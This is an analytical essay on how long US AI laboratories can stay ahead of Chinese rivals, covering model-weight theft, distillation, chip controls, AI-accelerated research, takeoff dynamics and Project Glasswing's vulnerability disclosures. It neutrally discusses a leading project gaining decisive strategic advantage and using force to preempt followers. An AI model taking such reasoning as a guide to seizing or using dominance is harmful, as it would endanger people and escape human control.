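Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, set out five levels of protection. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises them as follows:

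| Security level | What a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Most opportunistic professional attacks of moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions |
| 5 | Most operations to which those institutions give top priority |

The *Financial Times* cited two people familiar with the matter who put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, gives the fullest account of this report, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) reports the same rating. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both companies below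 level 3. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* earlier estimated that OpenAI was slightly above level 2, so security may have improved somewhat.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's security standard, which covers attacks by criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover attacks by a state that makes a special effort against Anthropic. The company expected to need a higher standard, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

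Recent break-ins suggest that the low ratings are deserved. Attack Surface AI reports that unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day Anthropic began the model's limited release. In July, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Using a model or entering a company's systems is still far from having the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

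That record is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had stolen a model would probably keep quiet about it. The distillation campaigns are somewhat better evidence that the weights have not been stolen, because Chinese companies would have little reason to collect tens of millions of answers from models whose weights they already had. But a government could hold stolen weights without sharing them with those companies.

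Better protection against theft is possible but would take time to build. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking models' output, which would increase the time needed for a covert theft of model weights from minutes or hours to days or years. Securing facilities and the hardware supply chain would probably take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Until that work is done, keeping a lead over a determined and capable state depends partly on luck.

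### Stolen methods

A follower that steals a laboratory's methods, such as its software, training recipes and notes on what failed, still has to train a model, which takes months and a lot of chips. But it can use the methods for later models too. In the formula above, stealing weights resets the gap to zero, and stealing methods raises *r*. A follower that got both would catch up at once and then fall behind more slowly.

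Spies have many ways to learn a laboratory's methods because many employees need to know them. In 2024 US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, Axios reports. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. American laboratories now hire from US intelligence to counter state espionage, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). A laboratory can limit who knows what, but this also makes it harder for its researchers to learn from one another.

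### Access to chips

Chips let a follower train its own models, run more experiments and use copied or stolen work, even though they contain none of the leader's AI research. Chips stay useful for several years, so even a short lapse in controls on them can have a lasting effect.

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the restrictions do not fully block access. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, describes federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. American law did not stop this because it covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill against the practice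 by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May. On 16 November Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne.

Physical goods such as chips are slower to move than files are to copy, and easier to intercept. Lambert thinks that a complete ban on distillation is almost impossible to enforce and that restricting chips would achieve far more.

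### How a leader can stay ahead

More computing power lengthens a lead directly, by allowing larger training runs, and indirectly, by allowing more experiments, which use most of AI companies' computing power. Anthropic argues that this advantage compounds, since more experiments lead to better methods, which get more out of the same chips. Epoch finds that many of the most notable inventions came from the laboratories with the most computing power. Automated research would strengthen the effect, because the leader could run more copies of a better AI researcher.

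Secrecy hinders several kinds of copying. A leader that keeps a breakthrough secret denies its rivals both the method and the knowledge that it works. It can also make its models' answers less useful to copyists. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests a method in which a model writes sound reasoning, then rewrites it to be less useful for training other models. Two fairly capable open models did worse when trained on the rewritten version. Telling the original model to write unhelpful reasoning from the start had almost no effect. The three US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected copyists, but a laboratory that suspects the wrong customer will give a legitimate, paying user worse service.

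The most effective protection against distillation is to keep the best model internal, since followers can't copy answers they never see. The laboratory can still use the model for research and to generate training data for weaker public versions. But it forgoes revenue that could pay for chips, and Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will stop selling access to its models soon. Keeping a model internal also doesn't protect it from theft, and a model that outsiders can't use does little to improve their defences.

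### Could the lead grow to 12 to 24 months?

Anthropic estimated in May that the American lead was at least several months. It wrote that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028 if they stopped distillation and the evasion of chip controls. Anthropic has an interest in this policy because it competes with the companies it wants to restrict, but a simple calculation gives some idea of whether the claim is plausible.

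Suppose that a model's capability depends only on the computing power behind it, with better methods counted as if they were extra chips. Suppose also that the leader has *k* times as much as the follower, and that its total grows *g*-fold each year. The backward gap in months is then

12 × log *k* / log *g*.

Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If the US total grows tenfold a year, China's sector would have as much computing power as the United States had twelve and a half months earlier. If the US total only triples each year, that gap would be 26 months. Anthropic's range is therefore about what such an advantage would produce, provided that followers can't make up for the missing chips.

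Distillation can partly make up for a follower's shortage of computing power. If it cuts the computing power a follower needs to a third, in line with Epoch's "several-fold" estimate, the leader's elevenfold advantage shrinks to less than fourfold, and the two gaps fall to about seven and 14 months. Today's backward gap of about six months is close to the lower figure, which suggests that stopping the leaks would produce a lead near the bottom of Anthropic's range. The match may well be a coincidence, because the true ratio of computing power is uncertain and followers have other ways to catch up. If distillation helps followers less than Epoch thinks, stopping it would also add less to the lead.

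A lead also takes time to grow, because the backward gap can widen by at most one month per month, and only if the follower makes no progress. For the gap to grow from six months now to 12 by the end of 2028, Chinese developers would have to advance at three quarters of the American pace for two years. For it to reach 24 months, they would have to advance at a quarter of that pace. The gap that Epoch AI measures has shown no lasting increase since 2023, so they have done much better than that so far. Two months after Anthropic's paper, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that China could close the gap quickly even if American laboratories pulled ahead again. Kimi K3 shows what followers can do while the leaks continue, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's paper, because nobody had stopped the leaks in the meantime.

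Critics also worry that controls will push China to make its own chips or find methods that need fewer chips. DeepSeek V4 is some evidence for this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek optimised the model to run on Huawei's chips, apparently at Beijing's direction. But US officials say DeepSeek trained it on smuggled Nvidia chips. If so, Chinese chips are good enough to run a strong model for users, but training it still depended on American chips.

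Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chipmaking years before the controls. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's planned chip output would provide 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China also lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and rejected the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

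Anthropic's argument is the stronger one for the next few years. Epoch AI also thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is much less sure about the longer run, when Chinese chipmaking could catch up. The controls may well give the leader more time now but leave it with a more independent rival later. That is a good tradeoff if the most dangerous period comes before the early 2030s. If it comes later, the leader could face a follower that no longer needs its chips, and would have lost one of the main ways to slow that follower without force.

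### The channels compared

| Channel | How quickly it helps a follower | What the follower gets | How far the leader can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and staff | Months | Ideas, which it must still turn into a model | Partly, by publishing less |
| Distillation | Weeks | Part of the ability of any model it can query | Partly, or completely by withholding the model |
| Stolen weights | A day | The whole model, without the means to improve it | Largely in principle, but protection against states takes years |
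| Stolen methods | Months | Lasting know-how, which still needs chips | Partly, because many employees know the methods |
| Chips | Months to years | The capacity to train and run its own models | Mostly through governments, and never completely |

These channels reinforce one another. Smuggled chips make stolen weights more useful, and a follower with copied reasoning examples gets more out of its own reinforcement learning. A leader that closes one channel gives its followers more reason to use the rest. If American laboratories withdrew their best models from sale, for example, followers could no longer distill those models and would have a stronger motive to steal the weights.

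The leader can't quickly close every route by which rivals catch up. It can withdraw a model within a day, but chip controls take years to have their full effect, and security strong enough to stop a determined state takes years to build. A laboratory that doesn't take the theft of its model weights seriously until it is six months ahead will probably remain vulnerable to it for its entire lead.

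## How much is a month of lead worth once AI does the research?

Judging by released models, American laboratories are about six months ahead of the best Chinese developers. If AI doubled the pace of American research, the laboratories could do a year's worth of ordinary research in those six months. But if it also doubled the pace in China, Chinese developers might reach the current American level in three months. Automated research can therefore make a lead more valuable or shorter, depending on who gets the speed-up.

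### From calendar months to research months

The speed-up factor can change while the lead lasts. If *s*(*t*) is the leader's factor at time *t*, the effective lead *E* is the sum of these factors over a calendar lead of *L* months:

*E* = ∫ *s*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *t* = *L*.

For any steady or evenly rising factor, this is the average factor multiplied by the length of the lead. A calendar lead of six months gives:

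| Speed-up factor over the six months | Average factor | Effective lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 1 | 6 months |
| 2 throughout | 2 | 12 months |
| Rising evenly from 2 to 10 | 6 | 36 months |

Thirty-six months of ordinary progress is a lot. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 29 months apart.

When the factor is rising, most of the effective lead comes late. In the last row, the first three months contain 12 months of ordinary research and the last three contain 24. If a theft let the follower arrive one month early, the leader would lose the final and most productive month, worth just over nine months of ordinary research, or about a quarter of the total. With a steady factor of two, the leader would lose two months of ordinary research out of 12.

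These figures assume that the follower stays six months behind the leader. That could happen if each project's pace depends only on its own AI, because the follower would then go through the same acceleration six months later. Similarly, if two trains leave a station ten minutes apart and speed up in the same way, the distance between them grows, but the second still passes every signal ten minutes after the first.

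### When everyone speeds up together

Now suppose that most progress is shared, through the papers, staff moves and copying that help followers catch up, and through AI models that any laboratory can rent. Everyone's research then speeds up at about the same time. If the follower would have needed *D* months at the ordinary pace to work out what the leader already knows, it needs only *D*/*s* months when research runs *s* times faster. At tenfold speed, a 12-month lead shrinks to 1.2 months, or about five weeks. To stay a full year ahead at that speed, the leader would need to know things that would take the follower ten years to work out at the ordinary pace.

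The leader also works ten times faster, so it can still do 12 months of ordinary research in those five weeks. But it has less calendar time for anything that AI doesn't speed up, such as installing equipment or negotiating with a government.

In most realistic cases the follower shares some of the acceleration but not all of it. Let *r* again be the follower's pace as a fraction of the leader's. The forward gap in calendar months is then

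*D* / (*rs*).

Suppose that the leader starts 12 ordinary months ahead and its speed-up factor jumps from one to ten:

| Follower's pace relative to the leader's | Forward gap before the jump | Just after the jump | After a year at the new pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 months | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |
| 90% | 13.3 months | 1.3 months | 2.7 months |
| 50% | 24 months | 2.4 months | 14.4 months |

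In every row, the jump cuts the forward gap to a tenth. If the follower moves at 90% of the leader's pace, the leader's distance doubles over the following year, from 12 ordinary months to 24, but its lead is still less than three calendar months. Only the leader with a much slower follower regains a long calendar lead.

The effective lead at any moment is the forward gap multiplied by *s*, which equals *D*/*r* because the speed-up factor cancels out. Faster research therefore adds to the effective lead only if it increases the distance between the projects or if the follower fails to keep pace. If everyone gets the same speed-up, the leader has the same amount of research time as before, but it passes in fewer weeks.

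### Can one project win a gradual takeoff?

This squeeze weakens a well-known argument that no single project could pull far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Many people drew that conclusion from Paul Christiano's expectation of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture but still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to gain such an advantage.

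Kokotajlo claims that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No state ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, but one that did could probably have beaten them. If progress is ten times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it is a hundred times faster, a lead of less than four months should be enough.

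Kokotajlo then uses a simple model to explain how a project could get that far ahead. Each project makes discoveries and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Everybody can use the published ones, so the leader is the project with the most secrets, and it doesn't have to make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. If discoveries speed up further research, the leader's stock of secrets grows faster than anyone else's. Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks to become 10 or 100 times more frequent, because the people and institutions would be much the same as today. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build a bomb.

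The essay overstates what a shorter lead would be worth. It equates six months with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but six months multiplied by 10 to 100 is five to 50 years. Five years is far short of the 30 years the argument requires.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake and conceded that the original argument was wrong. In the model, the leader's stock of secrets grows, but the historical comparison depends on a lead measured in years. As research speeds up, each year brings more discoveries, so the same stock of secrets represents less time. If everyone kept all their discoveries secret, the calendar lead would stay constant, as with the two trains. If 90% of the leader's new ideas came from public research, its stock of secrets would grow slightly while its calendar lead shrank sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard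 as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

One reader replied that military superiority might depend on the distance in ideas rather than on calendar time, and Kokotajlo allowed that this could be right. An ironclad beats a wooden ship even if the enemy is only ten weeks from building its own, but a navy with a ten-week lead has to build its ironclads and win the war in that time. This is less of a problem for a leader whose advantage is in software, which it can copy and use at once, than for one that needs factories. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, though a company with a narrow lead in a crowded field would have a much smaller share than that.

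### Comparing the lead with the takeoff

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a given lead matters more in a shorter takeoff. If the nearest follower is six months behind and takeoff lasts three weeks, the leader finishes before the follower starts. If takeoff lasts five years, both projects are in takeoff for four and a half of those years, and the follower has plenty of time to copy the leader, find allies or overtake it. Bostrom therefore expects a fast takeoff to produce a single dominant project and a slow one to leave several in contention.

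The ratio of lead to takeoff is easy to connect to the effective lead. Suppose that takeoff requires *W* months of ordinary research. At a constant speed-up factor it lasts *W*/*s* months, so the lead as a fraction of the takeoff is

*L* / (*W*/*s*) = *E*/*W*.

If *W* is 120 months, takeoff lasts five years at a factor of two, and a six-month lead covers a tenth of it. At a factor of ten, takeoff lasts a year and the same lead covers half. At a factor of 40, takeoff lasts three months, and the leader finishes three months before its follower starts takeoff.

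These examples assume that the lead stays at six calendar months. If everyone's research speeds up equally, the lead shrinks in proportion to the takeoff. Six months of work at the ordinary pace is a twentieth of a takeoff that requires 120 months of such work, however fast the work is done. A fast takeoff therefore favours the leader only if its own project speeds up first and its followers speed up later. A leader that sells its best research model to everyone gives up some of that advantage.

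The distinction also matters for preemption. A leader that has completed takeoff before its follower begins can probably stop the follower with far less force than it would need against an equal. If both projects are in takeoff and the leader is only five weeks ahead, it may be barely stronger than the project it wants to stop, and it has only five weeks to decide whether to act.

### How much faster is research now?

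METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed measurement of the speed-up inside a leading laboratory. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

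METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate, and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main evidence that METR could publish was a trend in Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Both explanations concern measurement, so the difference between 1.9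 and 1.4 is poor evidence that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals.

The estimate also depends on whether it includes unreleased models, and adding the newest internal ones raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. The newest internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

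METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the speed-up from AI alone at about 1.7, which is 2 raised to the power 0.8. At that speed-up, a six-month lead is effectively a lead of about ten months. If every cause is counted, six months at Anthropic contain between 6.6 and 17 months of progress at the earlier pace, across the full range of METR's analyses.

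Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated purpose was to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible precaution for a company protecting a lead, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

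Anthropic had given a lower public estimate in August, when it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

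A rival government that read only the public version would probably have underestimated Anthropic's pace. It could estimate the calendar lead from the release dates of Anthropic's models, but it had no comparable way to measure the speed-up factor. Effective leads are therefore even harder for outsiders to judge than calendar leads, and each side may be badly wrong about how much the other can do in the next six months.

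By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. AI had automated some parts of the work, but humans were still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen steadily.

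By late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, because AI could be responsible for much of the progress without raising the overall pace if the remaining improvements had become harder to find. The laboratory's research may also have sped up since October. But the October report is the better guide to Google's pace that autumn, because it was a formal assessment and Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't include a speed-up factor.

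If AI made Anthropic's research 1.7 times as fast and Google's no faster, Anthropic would gain about eight months of normal-speed research on Google in a year. The December ranking by Artificial Analysis shows no such gap, with Google's best model only three points behind Anthropic's. Google may have compensated with more computing power, or Anthropic's best models may still be unreleased. The two laboratories may also have been much more alike than their reports suggest.

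### Could the factor reach ten?

A laboratory needs far more than twice the research labour to make progress twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through larger training runs and better methods, and AI researchers directly speed up only the methods. If training compute grows no faster, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed.

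Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so the pace at which methods improve depends on the square root of each. With the same supply of chips, making methods improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much research labour. After several months the easiest improvements are gone, and keeping up that pace takes still more labour. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that labour has to rise about tenfold, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

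In the same model, a tenfold speed-up looks very hard to achieve. If half of ordinary progress comes from better methods and half from larger training runs, methods would have to improve 19 times as fast to make total progress ten times as fast. That would take about 360 times as much research labour, even before ideas became harder to find. A laboratory can run many copies of an AI researcher, but every copy uses chips that could have run experiments. The task would be easier if the supply of chips grew faster or if AI chose its experiments much better than people do.

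Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, have modelled whether the process could feed itself. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the core of this approach. Let *A* be how efficiently an AI system uses computing power, and let *N* be the amount of research labour. Efficiency then improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *δN*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>,

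where *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ* is at most one, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The positive number *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Once AI does all the research, labour is the computing power available for it, *C*, multiplied by efficiency. A system that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. Replacing *N* with *CA* gives

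d*A*/d*t* = *δC*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>.

Progress speeds up with each doubling if *λ* is greater than *β*, because the extra researchers then more than make up for the harder problems. If *λ* exceeds *β* by 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the next takes a little over four months and the one after that takes three. If *λ* is 0.5 below *β*, the doublings take six months, then eight and a half, then 12. Whether research speeds up or slows down during a lead therefore depends on which of the two numbers is larger, and both are poorly known.

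The equation also shows how a shortage of chips slows a follower. If *λ* is 0.5, a leader with four times the follower's computing power improves twice as fast at the same level of efficiency. That corresponds to the 50% row in the earlier table, where the leader was more than 14 months ahead after a year. But a follower that copied the leader's methods as they appeared could move much closer to the leader's pace.

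Ord objects that such equations treat improvement as continuous, when each improvement takes time to design, train and put to use. Ord calls this time the generation time. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, improving the methods for the main training run takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. The fastest kinds of improvement change only a small part of the system, so they probably run out soon unless the slower ones advance too.

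A lead can also be measured in generations of AI. A six-month lead is one generation if each generation takes six months to develop, and three if each takes two months. If capability doubles with each generation, the leader would be twice as capable as its follower in the first case and eight times as capable in the second. Leaders should therefore gain most from acceleration while generation times are falling and followers have not yet caught up with the faster process.

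Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. In the trajectory he considers plausible, progress accelerates as AI takes over from people, stays for a while at a much faster, steady exponential rate, then levels off as the systems approach some limit. A follower that stayed six months behind throughout would be furthest behind in capability during the fast phase, then catch up as the leader's progress ended. If the limit is well below what the leader needs to dominate its rivals, even a very fast takeoff may give it only a temporary advantage.

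AI's uneven abilities may slow research sooner. For METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued rapid gains on longer tasks, but weaker performance where success depends on judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Ten effective months may therefore include much more than ten months' worth of coding but much less work on deciding what to study.

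So far, these limits have not visibly stopped the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version. Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues now expect that in 2027 AI will be so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. Before METR's assessment, the most bullish member of the group gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029. The new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down by much.

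A factor of about two is still far from such a forecast. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an intelligence explosion, because a process can speed up for a while and then stall, or the reverse. A leader can reasonably plan on a factor of one and a half to two for the coming months, and should prepare for it to rise. But a plan that needs 36 months of research from a six-month lead relies on a sixfold acceleration, which no laboratory has yet demonstrated.

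Ord suggests requiring frontier labs to report their generation times, especially for their main training runs and for reinforcement learning. Rivals would then have at least one figure for judging how fast the leader was moving. The leader might resist for that reason, as Anthropic did when it removed METR's most informative evidence.

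## Can defences be ready before followers catch up?

Faster research lets a leader design more defences in the same time, but a design protects nobody until people use it. Putting a defence in place means finding the weakness, making a remedy, testing it, distributing it and getting people to adopt it. AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others.

Suppose that a defence includes *a* months of work that AI can speed up and *b* months that it can't. With a speed-up factor of *s*, the defence takes

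*a*/*s* + *b*

months. If a defence normally takes a year and half of that is research, doubling the speed of research cuts the total to nine months. A tenfold speed-up cuts it to 6.6, and nothing can bring it below six. Acceleration can even leave the leader worse off. If its first dangerous follower is also a year away, the defence is ready just in time at the ordinary pace. If research then doubles in speed for both projects, the follower arrives after six months and the defence still takes nine.

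Finding weaknesses has become much faster. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. AI can also quickly draft remedies, such as a software repair or the genetic sequence for a vaccine. A computer can then run thousands of checks on a program overnight, but a vaccine trial has to wait until enough volunteers have been exposed to the disease. Distribution takes minutes for a phone update but months for vaccines or protective masks, which have to be made in factories. Adoption mostly depends on law and habit. A hospital may put off an update because it can't switch off the machine that needs it, and a company may ignore a safety measure until a regulator requires it.

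Scientists already see work piling up at the later steps. Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, and about 25% had a smaller one. Their paper, *AI in Science: Early Insights*, concludes that the bottleneck moves to testing and checking. Unlike a backlog of hypotheses, which does little harm, a backlog of known security flaws is dangerous because attackers may find the same flaws.

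### Project Glasswing

The closest real test of what defenders can do with a lead began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organisations that could use it to repair important software. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners in this effort, called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted that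 the software industry needed time to prepare.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. According to pancake's *Myths in R2Land* (2026), Mozilla's work took more than 100 developers roughly two months.

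Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Companies and governments depend on this software, but the people who look after it, called maintainers, are often volunteers. By November, six outside security firms had checked about a sixth of the suspected flaws, judging whether each was real and how serious it was. Most of the reports that maintainers received came directly from Anthropic without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' own request. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserves some of the early public figures, and the current ones come from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains:

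| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws still unrepaired rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Over those five months, maintainers repaired roughly 100 a month while Anthropic reported about 640. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if nobody found another flaw. This estimate probably overstates the problem, since some reports were only days old and others will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms. But it also excludes thousands of suspected flaws that nobody had yet checked.

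A single repair is fairly quick, averaging two weeks for a serious flaw in May. The delay for one flaw is the total time its steps take, but when thousands arrive at once, the delay depends on how many the slowest step can handle. Here the slow steps were human checking and repair, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By contrast, business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers.

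Critics give an even lower count. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference. The lower figure counts flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a repair, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products, which outsiders can't count. The low share of flaws fixed is therefore fairly accurate for volunteer-run software but is little evidence about other software.

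Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on an enormous number of devices, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws. They rated six as minor and had not yet judged the other nine. KIberblick also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's outside reviewers had confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but that figure includes duplicates and real bugs that no maintainer would bother to fix.

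Good reports can also overwhelm maintainers. In October Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects that asked for them. The maintainer of radare2, a program for analysing other software, signed up and two weeks later received 372 well-documented reports at one in the morning. He found no false alarms among them. He maintains radare2 alone as a hobby, and the project's rules call for fixing and publishing any known flaw within 24 hours.

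Defenders gained access in stages. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June, many of them in power, water and healthcare, sectors the first group had barely covered. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the US government then placed export controls on two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic shut off access for everyone. The interruption was temporary, but it shows that a leader's own government can reduce the time defenders have to prepare. In August, more defenders received the results of Mythos 5's scans without direct access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

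### When repairs cause damage

Even after a software repair, or patch, is released, it protects only those who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock computers in some 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. Attackers can also study a patch to learn what it repairs. Google has found hackers using language models to do this, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Users therefore have good reason to install a patch quickly, before attackers can exploit the flaw it reveals.

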